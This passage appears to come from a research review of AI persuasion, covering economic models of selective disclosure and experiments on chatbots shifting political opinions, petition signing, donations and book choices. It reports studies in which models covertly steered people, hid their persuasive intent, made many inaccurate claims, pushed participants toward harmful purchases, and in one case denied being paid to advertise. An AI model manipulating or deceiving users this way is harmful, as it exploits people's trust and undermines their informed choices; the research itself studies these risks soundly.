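Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms real listeners, limited rationality may be the reason. In *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022) modelled a particularly relevant kind of limited rationality. A product has two features, each worth a random amount to the buyer, and the buyer's limited attention means the seller can show only one. A seller without data picks a feature at random, while a seller that knows the buyer's tastes shows the one that buyer will like more. For example, ski resorts advertise family activities to parents and snowboarding to younger people.

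A wary buyer realises that the hidden feature must be worth less to her than the one she saw, while an unwary buyer assumes it is of average value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller shows a feature worth 0.8, the wary buyer estimates the total at 1.2 and the unwary buyer at 1.3.

Now suppose that two such products compete and only one seller can tailor its message. An unwary buyer compares the better of the tailored product's two features with a random feature of the other product, and so picks the tailored product two times out of three, even though the products are equally good on average. If the seller had ten features to choose from, it would win ten times out of eleven, without saying anything false. A wary buyer who corrects properly for the selection picks the tailored product only about 52% of the time in the two-feature case, so the correction removes most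 of the seller's advantage.

Hoffmann and colleagues find that tailoring can help buyers. For many distributions of values, wary buyers do better when sellers tailor, because they can infer something about the other feature from seeing the best one. Even unwary buyers can benefit if sellers compete on equal terms, since the exaggerations cancel out. Laws that require consent before sellers collect personal data can therefore harm buyers. These laws help when competition is weak or lopsided, when buyers are unwary, and when sellers can set personalized prices. People without AI may well face several of these conditions at once.

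How wary people are probably depends on the setting. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang ran an experiment on buyers who receive verifiable information (*Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, 2025). They suggest that people may be naive less often than it seems, at least when features of the real situation prompt scrutiny. A warm conversation with a familiar assistant may prompt little scrutiny.

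Easley and Ghosh showed in a simple model that biased updating may even help a decision-maker who faces a strategic opponent, because the opponent has to respond to the bias. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor knows that the judge is stubborn and won't convict unless she is at least 75% sure of guilt. The prosecutor's best investigation then flags only ten innocent people. The judge convicts 40 of the 100 defendants, and 90 of her 100 verdicts are correct.

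Listeners can also misinterpret facts they already have. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's 2021 article *Using Models to Persuade*, the persuader offers an interpretation of data that everyone can see, and listeners adopt it if it fits the data better than their own. Suppose a fund lost money for three years and then made money for two. Its promoter says that only the last two years count, because a new manager had taken over. The true explanation may be luck, but luck fits any particular run of results rather poorly, so listeners can reject a rival's true explanation in favor of a story made up afterwards to fit. An AI that can generate thousands of stories and test them against the record would presumably be good at finding one that listeners will adopt.

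*Shrouded Attributes* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows that competition can also fail in markets with hidden prices. Suppose a hotel charges $80 for a room that costs $100 to provide. Half the guests spend another $40 on overpriced parking and minibars that they hadn't thought about, so the hotel breaks even. An honest rival that charges $100 could warn these guests, but once warned, their best choice is to take the $80 room and skip the extras. The rival would pay for the warning and win no customers, so no hotel issues one.

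In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, Akerlof and Shiller argue that if people have a weakness that someone can profit from, a competitive market will normally contain a firm that exploits it, because firms that hold back leave the profit to others. The argument doesn't assume that people are unusually bad, and it suggests that cheaper ways to find individual weaknesses would lead to more exploitation even if nobody's motives changed. However, it gives little indication of how large the losses would be.

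### When persuasion gets cheaper

If AI makes tailored argument cheaper for everyone, most of the competition models predict a better-informed audience. If it becomes cheaper for only one side, they predict that outcomes will move towards that side. Neither prediction covers a government that can afford to reshape public opinion over many years. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change how many people support them.

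In the numerical examples, shifting support costs $k$ times the square of the change. If winning a policy is worth $H$ to the elite, the elite will pay to shift support by up to $\sqrt{H/k}$ in a single period. With $H = 1$ and $k = 25$, that is 20 percentage points, enough to overcome a 70% majority. With $k = 4$, it is 50 points, enough to overcome unanimous opposition.

A single elite that isn't sure what it will want next year does best by moving the public towards an even split, because a small push can then produce a majority either way. Cheaper persuasion moves the public there faster. When two opposed elites alternate in power, the one in office may prefer to build a majority just too large for its rival to reverse. That works only while persuasion is expensive. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions, when costs are low, the rival can reverse any majority and the public again ends up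 near an even split.

Both elites in this model have the same technology, and the public has none. If only one elite's costs fell, it could presumably build majorities that its rival couldn't afford to reverse, and the rival couldn't do the same. Public opinion would still decide every policy, although the public would have little influence over what that opinion was.

The models leave out two things that matter a lot for AI. The first is competition for attention. Hoffmann and colleagues limit what each seller can show, but their buyer still hears from every seller, and the results on competition also depend on rivals' evidence reaching the listener. Someone who spends every evening talking to one AI companion may never hear the other side, however good its evidence is.

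Economic models of persuasion also mostly assume that persuasion doesn't change the listener's aims. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out changes to the listener's payoffs, and economists still disagree about whether ordinary advertising informs people or changes their tastes. Suppose the prosecutor skips the investigation and spends a year convincing the judge that freeing a guilty person is 7/3 times as bad as convicting an innocent one. Her threshold for convicting falls from 50% to 30%, which is the probability of guilt she already assigned to each defendant. She now convicts all 100 defendants without seeing any evidence, and this is reasonable by her new standards even though 70 of them are innocent.

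## Experiments on changing opinions in conversation with AI

Economic models can show how far a persuader could move an ideal reasoner, but only experiments can show how far real people move. By late 2026, experiments had given fairly consistent results for one setting, a text conversation of roughly ten minutes with an AI instructed to argue for one side of a policy question. On average, people move about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that change fades within a year. Highly skilled human persuaders move people less.

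### Results from 2025

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or each other for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than humans.

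*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the finding that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the data was what made AI persuasive. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which later results suggest was a serious handicap.

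In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Most quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for steering them to an assigned answer. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a human persuader. Some would have chosen it anyway, so these figures overstate the effect of persuasion. Claude's influence fell as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they found Claude unreliable.

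In the largest project of 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes an AI persuasive. They had 76,977 UK adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute predicting about 1.6 more points. Post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves) could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different post-training were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to use lots of facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just said to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from human campaigning, such as reframing an issue in terms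 of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple prompt. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change someone's mind the most, and then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching one version of GPT-4o. The result partly supports the strategy-stealing assumption, because a group with little computing power can run a persuader about as good as a large company's. But someone first had to collect more than 56,000 conversations and measure how each one changed a person's opinion. Such a persuader also helps only people who want to spread a message, not those who only receive messages.

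The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when they told it to rely on information, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of all their methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

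Lying doesn't seem to be why the AI was persuasive. When researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, gave a simpler explanation for the false claims in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, saying that a model that has to produce a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones.

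American voters were harder to persuade. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 of them chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average shift at 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained a month later. They consider this larger than the average effect of political advertising. A co-author told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect", and Science News reported that the chats seldom changed how people planned to vote.

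In the same team's experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people moved about 10 points towards the candidate they liked less. Effects also reached 10 points or more for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. These results fit the idea that AI has less influence where most people have already made up their minds, though these electorates differ in other ways too.

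### AI against paid human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are exceptionally good at persuasion, which none of the work above did. It reports three experiments on political opinions, followed by a fourth on donations. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions. A website then connected them at random to an AI, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which ChatGPT-4o talked about something non-political. The control matters because chatting to a friendly AI, or rating the same statement twice, might shift the ratings by itself.

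The persuasive conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, were instructed to provide lots of information because that strategy had worked best in 2025.

Hackenburg and colleagues went to some lengths to give the humans a fair chance:

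| Human persuaders | Pay | Bonuses | Preparation | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12/hour | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24/hour | Prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30/hour | Prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
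| 19 professional canvassers | £140/hour | Prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were the best performers in a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten issues. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did.

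There is little sign that these averages hide a few exceptionally persuasive individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated effects for 318 individual persuaders, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below AI's. Their method pulls extreme results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 persuaders beat AI at the usual statistical threshold, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

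People without AI might hope to learn its methods and then do without it. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of this, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. The gap to AI narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with AI in the first experiment only, whereas the 4.6 in the table uses AI's results from all three.)

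Few voters talk to a champion debater, so a campaign advertisement may be a more realistic comparison. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and had others discuss the policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by an average of 20.3.

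For arguments against a higher minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 points for a video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The video figure is weaker evidence here, because the video failed to display and Chen and colleagues adjusted a result from an earlier study instead. The chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, a lot more than anyone can say in a minute. So the experiment compares a chat with an advertisement, and doesn't show whether AI makes better arguments than the people who write advertisements.

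In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models without a human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased agreement by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All four were more effective when they argued for the more liberal position. Claude's effect was 26.2 points in that direction and 11.8 in the other.

If this pattern held up, it would be evidence that some causes are easier to win support for, even when both sides have the same AI. But the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, so different people heard the two sides. The conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade, or the pattern may be specific to these two issues.

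### Speed, length and the number of claims

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. So Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of AI limited to about the debaters' message length and response time. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues explain these results by claim density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the average effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 should matter about as much as going from 20 to 40. When they held the number of claims constant, the difference between AI and humans was no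 longer significant.

Listeners' own ratings are consistent with this. With the restricted AI, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

This is decent evidence that volume matters, but there are reasons to doubt that the number of claims explains everything:

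- The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once. A reply that takes a minute and a half to arrive could also be less persuasive because the listener has lost interest.
- The R² describes group averages. It doesn't mean that anyone could predict 89% of the variation in how much individual people change their minds.
- The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims than before, a rise of 54%, which implies that they went from about three claims to fewer than five. They still persuaded people as well as the restricted AI did with 12. Either the debaters chose better claims or something else made up the difference.

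Other experiments also had mixed results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI try to argue people out of conspiracy theories they believed. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, compared with only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. But when the AI was asked for replies about half as long, which contained about a third fewer claims (18 instead of 26), the reduction was 13.8 points. Facts clearly matter in changing belief in conspiracy theories, but it's less clear that more of them work better. The experiment could only detect differences of 6 points or more, so a modest benefit from extra claims is still possible.

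Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the 2025 experiments and found no overall benefit. The prompt helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also rated the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The use of sources and numbers barely correlated with how much people's opinions changed, while suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, correlated most strongly. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems to be coming round. Facts may also be the wrong way to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a fact-heavy strategy was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures on petitions.

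Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why making more claims is sometimes more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, more claims might make it likelier that one of them is convincing, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last of these would look most like manipulation, but the experiments can't distinguish between the three.

AI's advantage in volume is hard for people without AI to match. They can learn a new argument in a few minutes, but nobody can learn to type 294 words in a second. Pasting in prepared text, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't allow, might close some of the gap, but human persuaders would still struggle to tailor long replies to each listener at AI's speed.

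### True and false claims

Unlike the persuaders in many economic models, those in these experiments could make false claims, and listeners mostly failed to notice. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly correlated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

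Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far people changed their minds. The total number of claims predicted a group's effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75 for accurate claims alone). So a persuader may have little reason to check its facts, at least in a single conversation with a stranger. It might have more reason if the listener will later find out that a claim was false, as the falling compliance in Liu and colleagues' quiz suggests.

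AI persuasion doesn't always leave people worse informed. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. Listeners couldn't tell which kind they were talking to, so the accuracy of what they heard depended on whoever built and instructed the model.

### Who changed their minds

The experiments suggest that AI can persuade a wide range of people, not just a susceptible minority. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard about, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

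Hackenburg and colleagues also examined how AI's lead over human persuaders varied with 14 characteristics of the listener. (A larger lead doesn't necessarily mean that AI persuaded a group more, because humans might have persuaded it less.) The lead was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. It was 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed and 3.7 among those who already mostly agreed, probably in part because someone who already rates a position 85 out of 100 has little room to move up. The lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. None of the other characteristics made a significant difference once the researchers had corrected for testing so many.

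In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group that discussed topics such as cats and dogs. The effect did not differ significantly between people with strong and weak beliefs. It was larger among people who trusted AI more, but was still 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust. Scepticism about AI therefore seems to offer less protection than one might hope. However, the evidence against a popular conspiracy theory is usually very good, and an AI arguing a weak case might have been less persuasive.

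### How long the changes lasted

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these participants, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, so AI still led by 1.5 points. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves slightly less weight than the main results.

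In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions was left after one month. If people kept losing about 60% of the remaining change every month, only 1% would be left after five months. In the 2026 follow-up, about 14% was left after a median of ten months. The models and issues differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that opinions drift back quickly at first and a small part of the change then lasts.

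How much the fading matters depends on when people make the decision. A campaign can hold its conversations in the week before a vote, so that most of the effect remains when people vote. But the will of the household with the wetlands might not take effect for decades, so a single conversation would probably make little difference to it.

A persuader who talks to the family every week could keep renewing the effect, and perhaps add to it. Or people might stop listening, as they began to in the quiz. The experiments here mostly measure one conversation at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and an eight-week trial of everyday chatbots offers some early evidence.

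### Limits of the experiments

Participants in these studies were paid to take a survey and followed long political arguments as part of the job. Most people avoid conversations like that. In the 2025 UK experiments, participants could leave after two turns with full pay and stayed for seven on average, so they presumably found the conversations fairly interesting. But people who sign up for paid surveys may be unusual in this respect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which makes it harder to say what would happen in a real campaign.

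Each conversation also presented only one side. Suppose someone talks to an AI for one side and then to a champion debater for the other. If the debater's effect simply subtracted from the AI's, that person would end up 4.6 points closer to the AI's position. The shift would be 8.2 points with a random layperson in place of the debater, and zero with an equally persuasive AI. The experiments didn't test whether the effects combine this way, and the person might instead remember the last speaker best or give up on the question. So the one-sided figures are most relevant where only one side has AI, or where the other side is never heard.

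The human persuaders were strangers who could only type. A friend or a doctor might do much better against AI, because people have reasons to trust them. Participants had no relationship with the chatbots either, so the results are weak evidence about the long-term AI companions that worried Barnes.

Finally, participants mostly answered questions about policies and candidates. Someone can change their mind about the minimum wage because they learned something about its effects, without changing what they ultimately care about. The argument against the strategy-stealing assumption is strongest when persuasion changes people's goals, and policy questions measure such changes only indirectly. But conversations with AI may be able to change goals too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong et al., 2026) reports that short conversations can change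 moral values.

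## Experiments on donations, petitions and purchases

Experiments on petition signatures, donations and purchases test the argument against the strategy-stealing assumption more directly than opinion ratings do. These actions transfer a little influence immediately, while a change of opinion moves no resources until someone acts on it. AI can persuade people to do all three, but the largest effects come from choices that people had little reason to care about.

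### Petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults in total. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers instructed the model to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of farmed pigs, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political, such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate site and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

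The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Newer models or different petitions probably explain part of the difference, because the same fact-heavy instructions raised signing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second. The second experiment also tested strategies designed to get people to act. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

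The kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. However, with only 15 data points, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. In the second experiment, the strategies differed so little in signatures that there was little variation for attitudes to explain. The correlations also compare groups, so they can't show whether the individuals who signed had changed their minds.

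Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

Much of the effect on signing therefore seems to come from mobilising values people already held. Someone who already wanted electoral reform and now signs a petition for it doesn't have a new goal. This is fairly reassuring about the worry that AI will replace people's goals. It also suggests that the effect is limited by how many people already sympathise with the cause.

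It is less reassuring about unequal capacity, because a persuader can still influence how people divide their time and money among causes they already care about. Signatures are a poor test of this, because people can sign one petition without giving up another, but the same experiments also included choices between causes. In the first, participants could earn money for the petition's sponsor by clicking a button, and could then switch the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the sponsor. In the second, those who had talked to the persuasive AI were 6.1 percentage points more likely to give the sponsor a 25p allocation. AI therefore redirected some money as well as prompting people to act, though the sums were tiny. It was much less successful at getting people to work, adding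 only 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100, and this effect was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

### Donations

Another experiment compared AI with professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

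People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than a control group that had discussed something non-political, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The difference between the AI and the canvasser was 14.7 points (95% CI 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence per person. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average.

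About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI led the canvassers by 1.4 points (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), so a small lasting difference is still possible. These results are roughly what we would expect if the conversation prompted a single gift without changing how much people cared about the charity. The fading of the effect matters less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the first donation. A fundraiser with an AI can also ask again cheaply.

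AI doesn't always increase giving. In the public policy part of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition and then to donate part of a bonus worth about $3 to a campaign group. Compared with reading one-sided cards, talking to the AI made people more likely to sign but had no detectable effect on whether they donated. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue about the policy, not to raise money, and had invented the campaign group, so nobody had heard of it. Either could explain why the result differed from the Save the Children result. The first would fit the petition experiments, in which changing people's attitudes and getting them to act seemed to be fairly separate tasks.

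AI also has a much smaller advantage when it can't hold a conversation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six social media posts asking for donations to six real cancer charities. GPT-4.5 had written three and humans three, all within 280 characters, and participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, and donors gave an average of 52.7% of their donations to the charities with AI-written posts. In the second, with 642 people, the human writers were members of the public competing for $10 prizes, and the average was 55.3%.

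This is close to a direct test of strategy-stealing, since the charities competed for the same money and only some of them had AI. A charity that wrote its own posts lost a little, but much less than the canvassers' results would suggest. The 280-character limit kept AI from using its advantage in volume. None of the writers were specialist fundraisers, and AI's lead over specialists might be even smaller.

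### Purchases

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 US eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the books shown to participants to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

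| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

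The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting sponsored books first had little effect. Talking to a chatbot also made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference, leading about 47% of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book with the neutral chatbot to choose a sponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly.

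Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, though those who did could usually say which books it had favoured. Labels and a warning cut the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent reduced the share who noticed bias to 14.6%, but it also reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by more than half.

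The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and raised doubts about the alternatives. Hedging about the other books predicted success better than any form of praise did, though this is only a correlation. An ordinary seller can choose how to describe its own product, but a shopping assistant also describes competing products. A rival publisher can't easily counter the assistant's descriptions of its books, however good its own advertising is.

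After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but indifference would explain the result about as well. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. Some people did mind the sponsorship. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups with persuasive chatbots, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

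An earlier experiment suggests that noticing the steering gives little protection against it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the UK discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with GPT-4 and say which they would buy. The researchers told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and told the assistant not to lie. Switching the favoured novel changed the choice of about 36% of people, which implies that about 68% chose the favoured one. While 39% did not think the assistant had tried to influence them, it also swayed those who had noticed, though perhaps slightly less.

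In both experiments, the promoted book was as likely as any other to suit the reader, so following the chatbot's advice did little harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could steer people towards bad choices. The 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or personal problems. Each purchase had one best option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist.

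About 60% of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a covertly manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% (the paper gives both) after a conversation with a neutral one. Even 28% is surprisingly high for an assistant that was trying to help, so some of the switching may have had little to do with manipulation. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference. Among people who discussed purchases, 13% of those with the basic manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one, as did 29% of those whose assistant had the list.

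A chatbot can also advertise to people who aren't shopping. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from their messages and worked matching products into its answers. The 179 participants used a version with or without advertisements for tasks such as planning meals. The chatbot added a sentence praising the design tool Canva to one participant's cover letter.

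Most people who received advertisements noticed products or brands (67% to 88%, depending on the group), but fewer realised that these were advertising. About half of those whose answers carried a "Sponsored" label didn't notice it. With GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, and some thought the advertisers' links were sources. One participant reported that the chatbot said no when they asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise.

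Tang and colleagues found that people can miss advertisements in a chatbot's answers, but they didn't measure whether the advertisements led to purchases. Their closest measure was the number of people who asked the chatbot about an advertised product, which was 27 of the 119 who received advertisements. In a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) say that many participants thought the AI had affected their decisions. But the 21 who planned to follow its suggestions in real life had mostly discussed subjects such as diet and exercise, and some of them had seen no advertisements.

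### Stakes and realism

The petitions were the most realistic of these tests, because real organisations received real names and email addresses, but signing them took very little effort. The donations to Save the Children were also real, but they came out of a £1 windfall, which people probably give away more readily than wages. AppcoUK's own donors to the charity had given about £36.50 each on average, some 170 times the 21 pence that the AI added. It is not known whether AI would still outperform canvassers with gifts of that size.

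Nobody in the purchase experiments spent their own money, because the books were free or the purchase was imaginary. The options were also often close substitutes. These conditions are probably part of why the effects were so large. Someone who is already taking a novel needs only a slight reason to choose one over another, while someone who had no plans to sign a petition has to be persuaded to do something extra.

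Even so, steering people between similar products could be worth a lot to a seller. Participants chose unsponsored books 73% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 39% of the time with the persuasive one. If real shoppers responded the same way, publishers that hadn't paid would lose almost half their sales through that chatbot, even if its users were about equally happy with what they bought. This kind of persuasion may therefore mainly hurt rival sellers.

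A persuader would also find it easiest to start a conversation with shoppers, who go to an assistant because they want a recommendation, whereas few people may want to talk to a political AI. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of US consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025. However, their participants had agreed not to look up the books online or consult another AI, and people buying a car would presumably do both.

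None of the experiments involved a decision as large as one about a pension or a will. Akbulut and colleagues' experiment was the closest in subject. Participants discussed how to divide an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between two funds, and could then invest a real bonus of about a dollar in the plan they had chosen. Talking to the AI made people more likely to invest the bonus than reading one-sided cards did. It did not make them detectably more likely to give up part of a bonus for a trial of a health supplement.

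## Field studies of campaigns, mass media and everyday chatbots

Outside experiments, people mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics, and they can stop whenever they like. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions much closer to everyday use and found that nearly all of the persuasive effect disappeared. Studies of television, which people watch for years, are less reassuring.

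### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

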